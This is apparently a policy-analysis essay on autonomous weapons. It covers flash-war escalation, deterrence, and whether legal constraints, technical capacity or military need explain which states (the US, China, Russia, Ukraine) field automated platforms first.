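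However, if waiting could cost a country most of its force and the war, *L* might also be 1,000. The threshold would then be 50%, and the machines would often fire on doubtful evidence. Horowitz makes a related argument in "When Speed Kills" (2019), that leaders who expect to lose a machine-speed war quickly have a reason to strike first. The danger of a flash war may therefore be greatest when both sides believe, rightly or wrongly, that the first few minutes will decide the outcome.

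People have prevented escalation when they had time to consider what an attack meant. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Soviet officers shot down an American U-2 and killed its pilot without Moscow's authorisation. President Kennedy decided against an immediate strike, though he said the missile sites should be attacked if they fired on more aircraft. The United States would have struck that day under an automatic rule to attack any battery that fired.

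In a tabletop game that CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran on uncrewed systems and China, experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols on their own, Breaking Defense reported. They thought the protocols would reduce accidents even if China refused to adopt them or agreed and then broke its promise. Current rules for ships and aircraft don't always make sense without a crew. For example, a captain may have to respond to a radio warning, but an uncrewed boat may have nobody who can answer in time.

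*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to reduce dangerous encounters between their navies. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. This could help officers learn, for example, that another country's uncrewed boats treat targeting radar as an attack. Governments may not want to reveal such details, because an enemy could use them to trick the software, but they could still agree on simpler rules, such as a minimum distance between uncrewed platforms.

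### Whether machines can make a threat credible

A tripwire is a small force whose loss would make its government likely to fight. The American, British and French troops in West Berlin during the Cold War couldn't have stopped the Soviet army, but they helped deter an attack because killing them would probably have brought their governments into a war. A few hundred robots might have fought just as well, but the Soviets could have destroyed them without putting the same pressure on those governments to respond.

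The restraint that Lin-Greenberg found may therefore weaken deterrence. If American officers won't go to war over a Predator, a rival who knows this can shoot down Predators at little risk. A government that wants drone losses to remain minor incidents can't easily use the same drones to convince a rival that any attack means war.

RAND found in its wargame that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crews with machines may not look like a weaker commitment to allies. Both could be true if allies judge commitment by more than whether vehicles have crews. The United States could automate every patrol aircraft near South Korea and still have tens of thousands of troops there, so automation would remove little of the tripwire unless those troops also left.

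Political scientist Amy Zegart has argued that cheap force can make some threats more credible. In the usual theory, a costly action shows resolve because a bluffing government wouldn't take it. Zegart replies that high costs can also suggest that the government will soon give up. Drones let a government keep up pressure for a long time, punish particular people or targets precisely, and shift more of the cost to the other side. The 259 foreign military officers she surveyed considered costly signals less credible than the theory assumes.

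Suppose a country threatens to patrol a disputed strait every day until its rival withdraws, and each patrol has a 0.5% chance of losing its aircraft. Over 100 days, the chance of losing at least one is about 39%. If the aircraft are crewed, the rival may expect public anger over a dead pilot to end the patrols. If the aircraft are uncrewed and cheap, the rival has less reason to think it can outlast the patrols.

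Zegart's argument works best for limited pressure that a government can keep up for months. It is less convincing for a promise to fight a major war for an ally, because an enemy could believe that the patrols would continue and still doubt that the government would send anyone to die. Her survey also measured what officers thought would be credible, which may differ from how leaders behave in a crisis.

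Governments might use the degree of autonomy as a signal. Players in the RAND game changed their autonomous settings to show resolve. In theory, putting a weapon in automatic mode makes a threat harder to withdraw, like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. But the signal works only if the other side sees it, and a change in software is usually invisible. When Japan and the United States made their missile defences fully autonomous in the game, China simply watched. If both sides made such a commitment before either understood what the other had done, they could start the flash war they were trying to deter.

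### Whether wars without casualties are easier to start

A government may be more willing to start a war if it expects few of its own soldiers to die. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that this would be a problem even if autonomous weapons killed no more civilians than crewed forces do. Better weapons would make the problem worse, because a country could replace more of its soldiers. The paper predicts more small conflicts between powerful countries and weaker public opposition to attacks on countries that can't fight back.

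American experience gives this some support. Lin-Greenberg cites research finding that presidents, national security officials and the public are all more willing to use drones than crewed aircraft. During the 2011 intervention in Libya, the Obama administration argued that the operation did not count as "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, which limits how long a president can fight without congressional approval. One of its reasons was that there were no American casualties or serious risk of them.

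But most of the aircraft over Libya had crews. NATO also bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, again mostly with crewed aircraft, and lost no one in combat. A powerful air force can already fight a much weaker enemy at little risk, so removing the remaining pilots would change less in such wars than in a war against a major power. Some governments also accept enormous casualties. Russia's losses in Ukraine did not persuade it to end the war, and other research that Lin-Greenberg cites suggests that the American public cares more about a war's aims and chances of success than about casualties.

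The main reply is that a war without casualties for the attacker still has casualties on the other side. Human Rights Watch estimated that the bombing of Yugoslavia killed about 500 civilians. A country under attack responds according to its own losses, and it may be able to strike the attacker's bases or cities. A major power that sends only machines against another major power therefore can't expect to keep its people safe. This should discourage leaders from starting such a war if they believe the enemy will hit back. But they may wrongly assume that the enemy will be as restrained as they would be after losing a few drones.

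Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a weaker country that can't reach the attacker's troops might turn to terrorism, assassination or attacks on civilians, because destroying more machines wouldn't put enough pressure on the attacker's government. They don't establish how often this would happen. Terrorist groups need people, money and a reason to think that attacks will help, and some attacks strengthen public support for a war. Still, leaders could overlook this risk if they count only the soldiers they no longer have to send.

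Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend requiring a significant human presence on the battlefield and having people fight alongside machines. This would preserve some of the political risk of going to war, but only by keeping soldiers in danger when a machine could take their place. A government could instead require its legislature to approve any sustained attack, whether or not its own forces were at risk. This check on leaders would not depend on endangering soldiers, although a legislature that expected no casualties might also be more willing to approve the war.

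## Three explanations of who would automate first

Requiring a legislature to approve every sustained attack restrains a government only if the legislature can refuse, and many can't. A common view is that governments without such checks would be the first to field fully automated weapons. Robert Work gave an early version of this view as US deputy defense secretary. According to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*, he said that "authoritarian regimes" might find independently acting weapons more attractive because such weapons would consolidate the ability to act.

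Politics matters less in two rival explanations. In one, the first to automate would be whichever power could build reliable machines and reorganise its forces around them. In the other, it would be whichever power was running out of soldiers or losing its data links.

### What counts as a constraint

A constraint is a rule or expectation that someone other than the decision-maker can enforce, and that stops, delays or raises the cost of letting machines use force. A general who leaves an automatic mode off because the software seems unreliable isn't constrained in this sense, and neither is a government that can't build the software. Constraints come from seven main sources:

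| Source | Who enforces it | What it could mean for an automated patrol aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Military lawyers, prosecutors and other states | No missions where the aircraft can't tell ferries from missile boats |
| Courts | Judges | An order to stop, or damages for the families of people it killed |
| Legislatures | Members who vote on budgets and wars | No money to buy it |
| Public opinion | Voters and protesters | Leaders lose office after a mistaken attack |
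| Alliance rules | Allies and foreign suppliers | No access to allied bases, or no spare parts |
| Professional norms | Officers, through training and promotion | Commanders won't launch it without a working data link |
| Developers' terms of use | The companies that supply the software | The software may not choose targets |

An actor can be free of some of these and face others. A monarchy without an elected parliament may have nothing to fear from voters, yet depend on American drones. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020), reprinted in Majalla, describes the conditions the United States set for drone exports in 2015. Buyers had to obey international law and could not use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. Washington could cut off ammunition and spare parts to buyers that did. Even France, a close ally, at one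 point needed American permission to deploy armed Reapers.

The United States faces constraints from all seven sources, but its executive can loosen some of them alone, for instance by rewriting Directive 3000.09. Others work only if someone enforces them. Jordan Schneider asked Horowitz what good the legal limits were if a defense secretary told commanders to kill everybody aboard a boat and no inspector general remained to object. Horowitz replied that this was a question of whether the Pentagon follows the law and had nothing to do with AI in particular. That is a fair answer about the weapons, but it means that a list of a country's laws is a poor measure of how constrained its government is.

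Developers' terms are probably the weakest of the seven. In 2018, after employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video. Maven continued with other suppliers, and Google has since accepted the Pentagon terms that Anthropic refused.

### How the explanations fit together

According to the constraint explanation, many militaries will want full automation at about the same time, and those with the fewest constraints will automate first. Autocrats who distrust their soldiers would gain the most, since machines don't refuse orders.

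According to the capacity explanation, who automates first depends on software, test ranges, combat data and organisation. Even a government with no legal limits can't field an aircraft that gets lost or attacks its own side.

The need explanation is that an army would automate because it is under pressure. It may be losing people faster than it can replace them, unable to keep its data links working, or short of recruits even in peacetime. Only some of these pressures favor full automation. Heavy casualties are a reason to take people out of the vehicle, while jamming and a shortage of operators are reasons to let the vehicle choose targets as well.

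All three can be partly right, because a military has to want full automation, be able to carry it out and be free to do so. If each condition has a date, the military fields its machines on the latest of the three. These dates are invented:

| | Needs the machines | Can make them work | Is free to use them | Fields them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 | 2036 |
| Autocracy | 2030 | 2038 | 2028 | 2038 |

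Constraints delay the democracy by three years, but it still goes first because it has a five-year lead in capacity. Anyone arguing that less constrained actors will lead has to show that the delay is longer than the democracy's lead in capacity, not just that constraints cause delay.

The dates also affect each other. An urgent need can bring the other two forward, because a war supplies data for training and testing and may lead a parliament to drop restrictions.

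### Why nearly every government is interested

Michael Horowitz's 2016 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?*, lists ISIS, democracies and autocracies as candidates in its subtitle. Horowitz observed that discussion of military robots focused on the United States because it used so many drones, and warned that looking only at wealthy democracies could miss important trends.

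Horowitz (2018) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that nearly all types of government have reasons to develop military AI. Democracies can use it to reduce the burden of war on their populations and the danger to their soldiers. In his view, AI does this better than remote control because it needs fewer people altogether. Autocracies "do not trust their people in the first place", so they are attracted to relying less on humans to fight.

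His third group is rich countries with high labour costs or small populations, such as Australia, Canada and much of Europe. They struggle to recruit soldiers and can spend money on machines instead. Gill, in *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, similarly expects AI weapons to appeal to countries in demographic decline, and to politicians who want to risk only "mangled metal and fried computers".

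But if nearly every government has a motive to automate, the motive doesn't explain which will automate first. Horowitz did not rank the motives by strength. He was also writing about military AI in general, and much of it, such as software that sorts drone video, doesn't replace any crew. He inferred his claim about autocracies from their incentives and did not test it against cases.

Public opinion in democracies can encourage automation as well as slow it. Voters who dislike the idea of killing machines also dislike losing soldiers, which gives their leaders more reason to buy the machines than a ruler who can ignore casualties has. Foreign Affairs' *How to Lose the Drone War* recounts that in 1965, as the war in Vietnam was becoming unpopular, President Lyndon Johnson told his defense secretary to find a technological solution for dangerous reconnaissance missions over the country.

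Some wealthy autocracies may have a different reason to automate first. They have money and foreign suppliers but few skilled soldiers, and cheap automated weapons would make up for the shortage. A democracy with a well-trained force would gain less. This reason depends more on need than on freedom from constraint, so a rich democracy that couldn't recruit enough soldiers would share it.

### Adoption capacity theory

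Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, from his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, explains why some militaries adopt an innovation before others. Under the theory, how fast an innovation spreads and how it affects the balance of power depend on two kinds of requirement.

Military innovations spread more slowly if each unit is expensive, and faster if they build on commercial technology that companies already have reasons to sell. An innovation is also harder for a military to adopt the more it changes what the service sees as its main task, or threatens the status of the service's leading group, such as the fighter pilots in an air force. Militaries that are younger, spend heavily on research and define their task broadly tend to adapt more easily.

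The aircraft carrier shows why money and technical skill aren't enough. Britain's navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the world's best at fighting with battleships and at first wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to do the same and failed, because launching and recovering aircraft at sea and coordinating them with other ships is difficult.

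Under this theory, the country with the best engineers would not necessarily automate first, because the leading military power has the most to lose from reorganising. Horowitz warned that the United States could end up like the Royal Navy. He thought autocracies had a different weakness. The centralised Soviet system was good at perfecting or adopting existing technology but less good at real innovation. An autocracy might therefore follow quickly but seldom go first.

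A Reaper flown by software would look the same as one flown by a remote pilot. Training the software takes a great deal of computing power, but running and copying it takes much less. The theory gives two forecasts for such automated platforms. If militaries can adapt commercial software, Horowitz expected it to spread quickly, with companies in countries such as Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore leading or following close behind. But some military software has no civilian counterpart, and all of it needs protection against jamming and deception. If meeting these military needs proves the hardest part, the United States, China and Russia would keep the lead.

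CNAS (2021) described militaries' pursuit of AI as more like their routine adoption of computers and networks than an arms race. This fits a theory in which organisations set the pace of adoption, although the description predates the war in Ukraine.

Horowitz acknowledged a risk of circular reasoning, because it can be hard to tell whether an organisation is able to adopt a technology until it has tried. Trust is also hard to measure in advance. Horowitz wrote in 2026 about "trust gaps", periods when a technology works better than its users believe. During such a period, a military could have dependable machines and still not use them.

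### The X-47B

The X-47B is Horowitz's example of organisational resistance. Northrop Grumman built two of these tailless jets, each about the size of a strike fighter, for the US Navy to test whether an uncrewed aircraft could operate from a carrier. One took off from the *George H.W. Bush* in May 2013 and landed on the ship that July. In April 2015 the X-47B became the first uncrewed aircraft to refuel autonomously in flight, according to a photo caption in *Stopping Killer Robots* (Sauer 2016). The navy never bought a combat version, and its next carrier drone became the MQ-25, a tanker.

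Horowitz sees this as bureaucratic politics blocking a technology that could have disrupted the navy. He notes that the air force, dominated by fighter pilots, had also hesitated to invest in drones. The case fits his theory well, because a stealthy uncrewed bomber would have competed with the crewed fighters at the centre of carrier aviation, while a tanker helps those fighters fly further.

Other explanations fit too. The X-47B was a demonstrator, so the navy always meant to stop flying it. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, reported that the navy had scaled back its planned combat drone to save money and was reviewing the project. The navy also had a practical reason to want a tanker, since it was using crewed fighters to refuel other fighters. Showing that resistance was decisive would require evidence that the navy had kept crewed projects with similar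 costs and similarly doubtful uses.

On any of these readings, the X-47B counts against a simple constraint explanation. The United States had a working aircraft years ahead of most rivals, and no court, treaty or public protest is known to have stopped it. The constraint explanation could cover the X-47B if pilots' attachment to the cockpit counted as a professional norm, but it would then be hard to distinguish from the capacity explanation.

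### Who acquired armed drones

No country has replaced its crewed forces with fully automated platforms, so researchers have to look at related technologies, of which armed drones are the best studied. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drone programmes than governments that mix features of the two. Countries with territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, which supports the need explanation. Technological capacity strongly predicted which countries would obtain the most sophisticated drones.

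*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), a later study with data from 1994 to 2019, found that until 2010 the type of government made no significant difference to whether countries pursued and obtained armed drones. From 2011 onwards, non-democracies were significantly more likely to do so, and the study attributes this change to China's entry into the export market.

According to the 2020 article, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of these bought from China, and nine of those 11 were not democracies when they first did so. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in those years. The United States exported armed drones to one country, France. A 1987 agreement intended to stop the spread of missiles restricted US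 exports. China had not formally joined the agreement and attached fewer conditions to its exports.

The constraint that mattered most was on the American seller, so the later figures support the constraint explanation less than they first appear to. The buyers were presumably just as autocratic before 2011, but they had few drones until somebody offered to supply them. Horowitz and colleagues expected the non-democracies' advantage to shrink after the United States relaxed its export policy in 2020. If it did, that would be further evidence that supply mattered more than the buyers' politics.

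Automated platforms could spread in the same way. If a capable exporter sold them with few conditions, the first country to use them in battle might be a customer that could not have built them itself. The capacity explanation would then correctly identify who developed the platforms but not who used them first. The customer would still depend on its supplier for software updates each time an enemy adapted.

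Armed drones are an imperfect guide to full automation because a person operates them. Most legal and moral objections to letting a machine choose its targets didn't apply to them, so constraints may matter more for full automation. None of the three explanations covers prestige, but Horowitz and colleagues found that countries seeking it were more likely to pursue armed drones. Prestige could at first delay full automation, since weaker militaries often imitate the visible forces of stronger ones. They may keep buying crewed fighters for as long as the great powers do, then give them up at about the same time as each other.

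Diplomatic positions are even less informative. A student thesis from the University of Pennsylvania, *Welcoming the "Killer Robot"*, compared the United States, Brazil, China, Russia and Egypt to see whether humanitarian beliefs, democracy or the ability to build autonomous weapons best explained their positions on banning them. It found equal support for all three explanations. A comparison of five countries can't separate the effects of three factors that often occur together, and a government can announce a position on a treaty with few consequences.

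### Whether a distrustful ruler would trust a machine

A ruler who distrusts soldiers may also distrust automated weapons, because nobody in the capital can change their orders once they lose contact. The fear that makes him want fewer soldiers may make him want to approve important attacks himself. He would also have to trust the technicians who maintain and reprogram the weapons.

Remotely operated platforms may suit a distrustful leader better than fully automated ones, since he could watch the few operators and still stop an attack. Heavy jamming would make these platforms less effective in a war against a major power, but they would work well against lightly armed rebels or protesters. A distrustful leader might therefore adopt remote control early and full automation late.

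Distrust can also damage capacity. Caitlin Talmadge argues in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that rulers who fear coups often promote officers for loyalty, restrict realistic training and keep commanders from sharing information. These practices would make it harder to test an automated weapon honestly. An engineer who expects punishment for a failed trial has a reason to report a success. But autocracies differ in how much they suppress bad news. A Russian specialist described the Uran-9 robot's failures in Syria in some detail at a conference, so at least some bad news could circulate in Russia.

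These arguments would look weak if a ruler who feared his own army let machines attack while out of contact but kept tight control over his human commanders. The constraint explanation would look doubtful if such rulers bought many uncrewed platforms but insisted on approving each attack.

### Whether safety rules slow a military down

Reviews and tests take time, so a military that skips them can field a weapon sooner. But if the weapon is unreliable, the military may not use it for long. Horowitz told Schneider that he wasn't very worried about an American drone swarm running out of control, partly because commanders have their own reasons to insist on dependable weapons. He acknowledged that other militaries might be different.

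After the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, commanders restricted the system so tightly that it was barely useful. Fixing its known faults beforehand might have let them leave it switched on.

Whether rules help or hinder probably depends on how serious a failure is. If a $500 drone misses, its makers can learn from the failure and the army can send another, so an army at war can test its drones in combat. A jet that costs tens of millions of dollars and flies near friendly aircraft can't fail as often before commanders ground it. Freedom from safety rules should therefore help more with cheap munitions than with reusable platforms. Researchers could test this by comparing how long different militaries take to get from a first prototype to routine unsupervised use, counting every weapon they withdraw after an accident.

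Rules can be badly designed. A review that adds two years of paperwork without finding any faults only slows a military down, which helps its rivals.

### What the public will accept

Most people say they oppose autonomous weapons. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter reported a survey of 1,000 Americans in which 55% opposed them and 26% favoured them. In late 2020 the polling company Ipsos surveyed almost 19,000 people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and found that 62% opposed the use of these weapons in war and 21% supported it. Majorities opposed it in the United States (55%), Russia (58%) and China (53%).

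If those answers are honest, citizens of rival powers differ less in their opinions than in their ability to act on them. American voters can vote a president's party out of office, while Russian and Chinese citizens have no comparable way to remove their leaders.

Opposition also weakens when people hear that others are developing the weapons. Horowitz ran two survey experiments for *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) and found that Americans became significantly more supportive if other countries or armed groups were developing them. A later survey of 2,500 Americans, *AI on the Battlefield?*, found the same effect when respondents read that either rivals or allies were already doing so. People who liked AI in general, favoured militarism and American dominance, or saw other countries as competitors were also more supportive, though these are only correlations.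 Competition did not change support for international cooperation to limit the weapons, so a government could probably build them while negotiating limits without losing public approval.

Public opinion therefore seems to stop being a constraint when people see a need for the weapons, at least in the United States. But these surveys covered development or use only in the abstract. None measured how people would react after an event such as an automated aircraft sinking a ferry, when opinion would be most likely to affect policy. They also didn't measure whether people wanted machines to replace crews or fight beside them.

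### Armed groups

Militias, insurgents and terrorist organisations face few of the seven constraints. They have no courts or legislatures to stop them, and many ignore the law of war. If freedom from constraint were enough to make a group automate first, they would be ahead of every state.

So far they have mostly used drones as munitions. War on the Rocks lists an attempt to assassinate the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, with exploding drones in August 2018, and the attack on Saudi oil facilities in September 2019, which it attributes to Iran and its militia proxies. A reusable platform also needs somewhere to land, mechanics, spare parts and a store of weapons, and a state's air force can bomb a fixed base once it finds one.

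Groups with a state sponsor can get around some of these limits. The New Lines Institute's *As drones proliferate authoritarian regimes profit* describes Iranian drone technology reaching the Houthis in Yemen, Hamas, and militias in Iraq. But a government that supplies long-range weapons may fear retaliation for how the group uses them, and can withhold parts or software if the group goes too far.

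Software is easier to obtain than aircraft. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee warned that armed groups could use off-the-shelf AI to make remote drones and swarms much more capable, according to openparliament.ca. A group willing to kill anyone in a crowd also doesn't need software that distinguishes soldiers from civilians, which is one of the hardest parts for a state to build. Armed groups could therefore be among the first to use crude munitions that select their own targets, even if they are among the last to field a fully automated platform.

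### What each explanation predicts

| | Constraint | Capacity | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which major power goes first** | The one with the weakest courts, legislature and press, especially if its ruler fears the army | The one with the best software, testing and data, if its services will reorganise | The one losing people, facing heavy jamming or short of recruits |
| **What democracies do** | Follow once a rival has gone first | Lead if they have the better machines and overcome resistance from their own services | Lead if they are at war or can't recruit |
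| **A government loosens its rules** | Fielding soon speeds up | Little changes until the machines are dependable | Little changes unless the pressure is already there |
| **An exporter sells automated platforms with few conditions** | Less constrained governments buy first | Many governments buy, but only those that can maintain and update them keep using them | Governments at war or short of soldiers buy first |
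| **A war ends** | The winner keeps its machines on the same settings | The winner keeps whatever worked | Operators and crews return to some of the work |
| **What armed groups do** | Automate early | Use simple munitions, and platforms only with a sponsor's help | Automate where jamming defeats remote control |
| **What would count against it** | A heavily constrained state goes first although a freer rival has equally good machines | A state with poor software and little testing goes first and keeps using the machines | A secure state with plenty of recruits goes first |

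## What the major powers and states at war have fielded

No major power appears to have replaced a crewed force with machines that choose their own targets. But some governments have moved further in that direction than others, and comparing them provides a first test of whether constraints, capacity or need explains who automates.

Much of the evidence about what a country has fielded comes from its parades, its manufacturers and its enemies. A parade shows at most that the country has built something, and a company's film of a strike doesn't show who chose the target. Outsiders also can't see whether an aircraft's software waits for a person's approval, so it matters who is making each claim.

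### American policy in 2026

The Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the text and described a new chapter on the future of targeting in a report carried by NDTV. The chapter describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It predicts a move towards systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

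The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any, and it keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but that reply was about what its AI does now, so it is compatible with a chapter about the future. Doctrine doesn't authorise any particular weapon, so an automated patrol aircraft would still have to go through the reviews in Directive 3000.09.

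In early June, President Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, but that period ended in early September, apparently without a published revision. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or kept the new version private.

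Congress has been moving towards both more autonomous weapons and firmer rules for them. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its draft would write the directive's review process into law and require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures and near misses.

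This law would be a stronger constraint than the current directive, which a future defense secretary could rewrite. The requirement for manual control could be the most restrictive part, because nobody can take control of an aircraft that has lost its data link, though lawyers might argue that a fail-safe that sends the aircraft home would meet the requirement. The committee also assigned the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work against adversaries who adapt, but the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. That cut would weaken the country's capacity to automate as well as its safeguards.

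The committee's text isn't binding unless both chambers pass it in a final act. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply uncrewed forces for all the services. The committee had already proposed a similar robotics command in Section 917 of its draft. Only the Senate version of the act contained that section when National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described it.

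The president can create the command if he notifies Congress, but he may need a new law to give it its own budget and buying powers. The Senate also has to confirm its commander. A Pentagon memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, set deadlines of 7 January for choosing a nominee and 1 October 2027 for starting operations. The memo still allowed for the possibility that Congress wouldn't pass the legislation, in which case Hegseth could delegate powers he already has.

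If government rules are what limits fielding, it should speed up soon after a government loosens them. We can't yet test this in the United States, because the Pentagon has not published looser rules for approving uncrewed weapons. It has only changed how it writes about the future and begun reorganising who buys these weapons.

### What the United States is buying

Hegseth said "we need both quality and quantity", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, though the command's supporters present it as a move away from expensive weapons. The purchases match his statement. The air force has ordered its first collaborative combat aircraft while continuing to buy F-35s and develop the F-47, both crewed fighters. The navy has picked Boeing to build its next carrier fighter, the F/A-XX, Military Times reported, and it will also have a pilot.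 Fighters ordered now will probably fly into the 2060s, so the services evidently expect to have pilots at least until then.

The army has come closest to replacing crews. In 2024 it cancelled a new armed scout helicopter after spending about $2 billion, and its leaders said drones and satellites had changed reconnaissance. In 2025 Hegseth ordered the army to reduce its crewed attack helicopter units and supplement them with swarms of cheap drones. These decisions removed some jobs for pilots, though the army still has hundreds of Apache attack helicopters. They left largely open who would choose the drones' targets.

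The army's plans went further in October 2026, when its acting secretary ordered a new command for autonomous systems, and autonomous units in branches that include aviation, armour and engineering. National Law Review lists what he wants to field faster by fiscal 2028, including autonomous combat vehicles, machines for breaching obstacles, teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and "autonomous fires". Fires are weapons such as artillery and rockets. The phrase leaves unclear whether people would approve attacks, because an autonomous launcher might drive itself and reload while a soldier still picks every target.

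Replicator, the Pentagon's earlier program to field autonomous systems in large numbers, is a reason to doubt such schedules. Hicks promised thousands by August 2025, but only hundreds had been delivered by then, according to press reports. No court or law is known to have caused the shortfall. The reported causes were unreliable systems, high prices, slow production and software that couldn't coordinate machines from different companies, all of which fit the capacity explanation.

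### China

China faces few of the constraints that apply to the United States. It has no independent courts, no legislature that could refuse to fund a weapon, and no published equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Xi Jinping also has reason to distrust his officers. Since 2023 he has removed two defence ministers and many senior generals, and in January 2026 the government put Zhang Youxia, the most senior of those who remained, under investigation. If freedom from constraints and fear of the army were enough to make a state field fully automated weapons, China should be well ahead of the United States.

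At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed stealthy uncrewed jets and very large uncrewed submarines. In November 2025 its air force released film of a GJ-11, a tailless stealth drone built to attack ground targets, flying with a crewed J-20 fighter and a crewed jamming aircraft. The film is good evidence that the three aircraft can fly together, but it doesn't show how the GJ-11 would choose a target or whether it waits for approval.

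China's navy has launched the *Sichuan*, an assault ship with an electromagnetic catapult. Analysts expect it to carry uncrewed combat aircraft, although the ship has a large crew. Chinese companies have also displayed uncrewed surface warships with missile launchers for sale at trade shows, but this isn't evidence that China's navy uses them in regular patrols.

China is buying crewed aircraft quickly. Outside analysts estimate that it has built more than 300 J-20s. Its navy commissioned a third aircraft carrier, the *Fujian*, in November 2025 and is adding a new crewed stealth fighter to fly from it. Two new tailless combat aircraft first seen flying in December 2024 both seem to have cockpits. China has also converted some old J-6 fighters into drones, but the air force had already retired the J-6, so the drones did not replace crewed jets in service. A converted J-6 may be most useful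 as a decoy or a one-way weapon.

Chinese military writers often complain about the "five incapables", commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Such weaknesses would be a reason to rely on software. But the Communist Party places political officers beside commanders to control the army, and neither officer can supervise an aircraft that has lost its communications link. The *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, has published articles arguing that AI should assist commanders, not replace them.

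Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The Chinese experts who wrote them worried about poor data, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust AI systems. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own. These articles aren't official policy, and an author who wants a bigger research budget has a reason to stress problems. Still, their complaints are mostly about capacity. Law and public opinion put few constraints on China, so it would be surprising if they worried these experts as much.

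### Russia

Russia's weak constraints and extreme need both imply that it should automate early. The need is extreme because Russia is losing enormous numbers of soldiers and faces heavy jamming.

Russia's closest equivalent to an uncrewed fighter is the S-70 Okhotnik, a stealth drone weighing about 20 tonnes. It first flew in 2019, and Russia intended it to operate alongside the crewed Su-57. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot one down over Ukrainian-held territory, apparently because its operators had lost control of it and didn't want Ukraine to capture it. Ukraine recovered the wreckage anyway, including the remains of a glide bomb, which confirms that Russia took an armed S-70 into a war zone. The episode also shows that Russia still needed a crewed aircraft to deal with a drone its operators couldn't control.

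Russia has gone further with munitions. ZALA has claimed that its Lancet loitering munition can recognise targets automatically, but much of the published footage is consistent with an operator choosing the target and locking onto it. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service described a more autonomous drone, the V2U, which it said searches for and selects targets by itself, using a Chinese-made minicomputer with an American Nvidia processor. Ukraine is a better source than ZALA because it has examined captured drones and isn't selling them, though it also has an interest in showing foreign governments where Russia gets its chips. If the description is right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. It is still a munition, and no crewed vehicle has been retired because of it.

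Russian factories keep delivering crewed Su-34, Su-35 and Su-57 jets. The air force protects its pilots from air defences mainly by having them release glide bombs from tens of kilometres away, often from behind Russian lines. This costs less than building an uncrewed bomber, and Russia could adopt it at once.

During a UN debate in May 2023, a Russian diplomat said that many delegations gave priority to human control, but "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different" (Institute for Security Studies, *Is Africa the next frontier for autonomous weapons?*). A government holding back for legal or moral reasons would have little reason to say this. Russia's difficulty in building an automated platform more likely comes from weak electronics, limited testing and the priority it gives to weapons it can use immediately.

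### Ukraine

Ukraine is the best comparison for Russia because the two fight on the same ground, with similar jamming and a similar shortage of people. But Ukraine has an elected government (though martial law has postponed elections), a freer press and allies whose opinion it can't ignore. If these political constraints had a large effect, Russia should be clearly ahead in weapons that choose their own targets.

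Russia isn't clearly ahead of Ukraine. The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its Scout drone had carried out a small number of attacks without human oversight, about two years before Ukraine described Russia's V2U. Nobody has independently confirmed this, and Saker has an obvious motive to claim it. The Hornet may also search for vehicles by itself, but accounts of it conflict. The comparison doesn't show that constraints have no effect, because Ukraine's greater freedom to work with foreign software companies could have offset any advantage Russia gained from its freedom from constraints.

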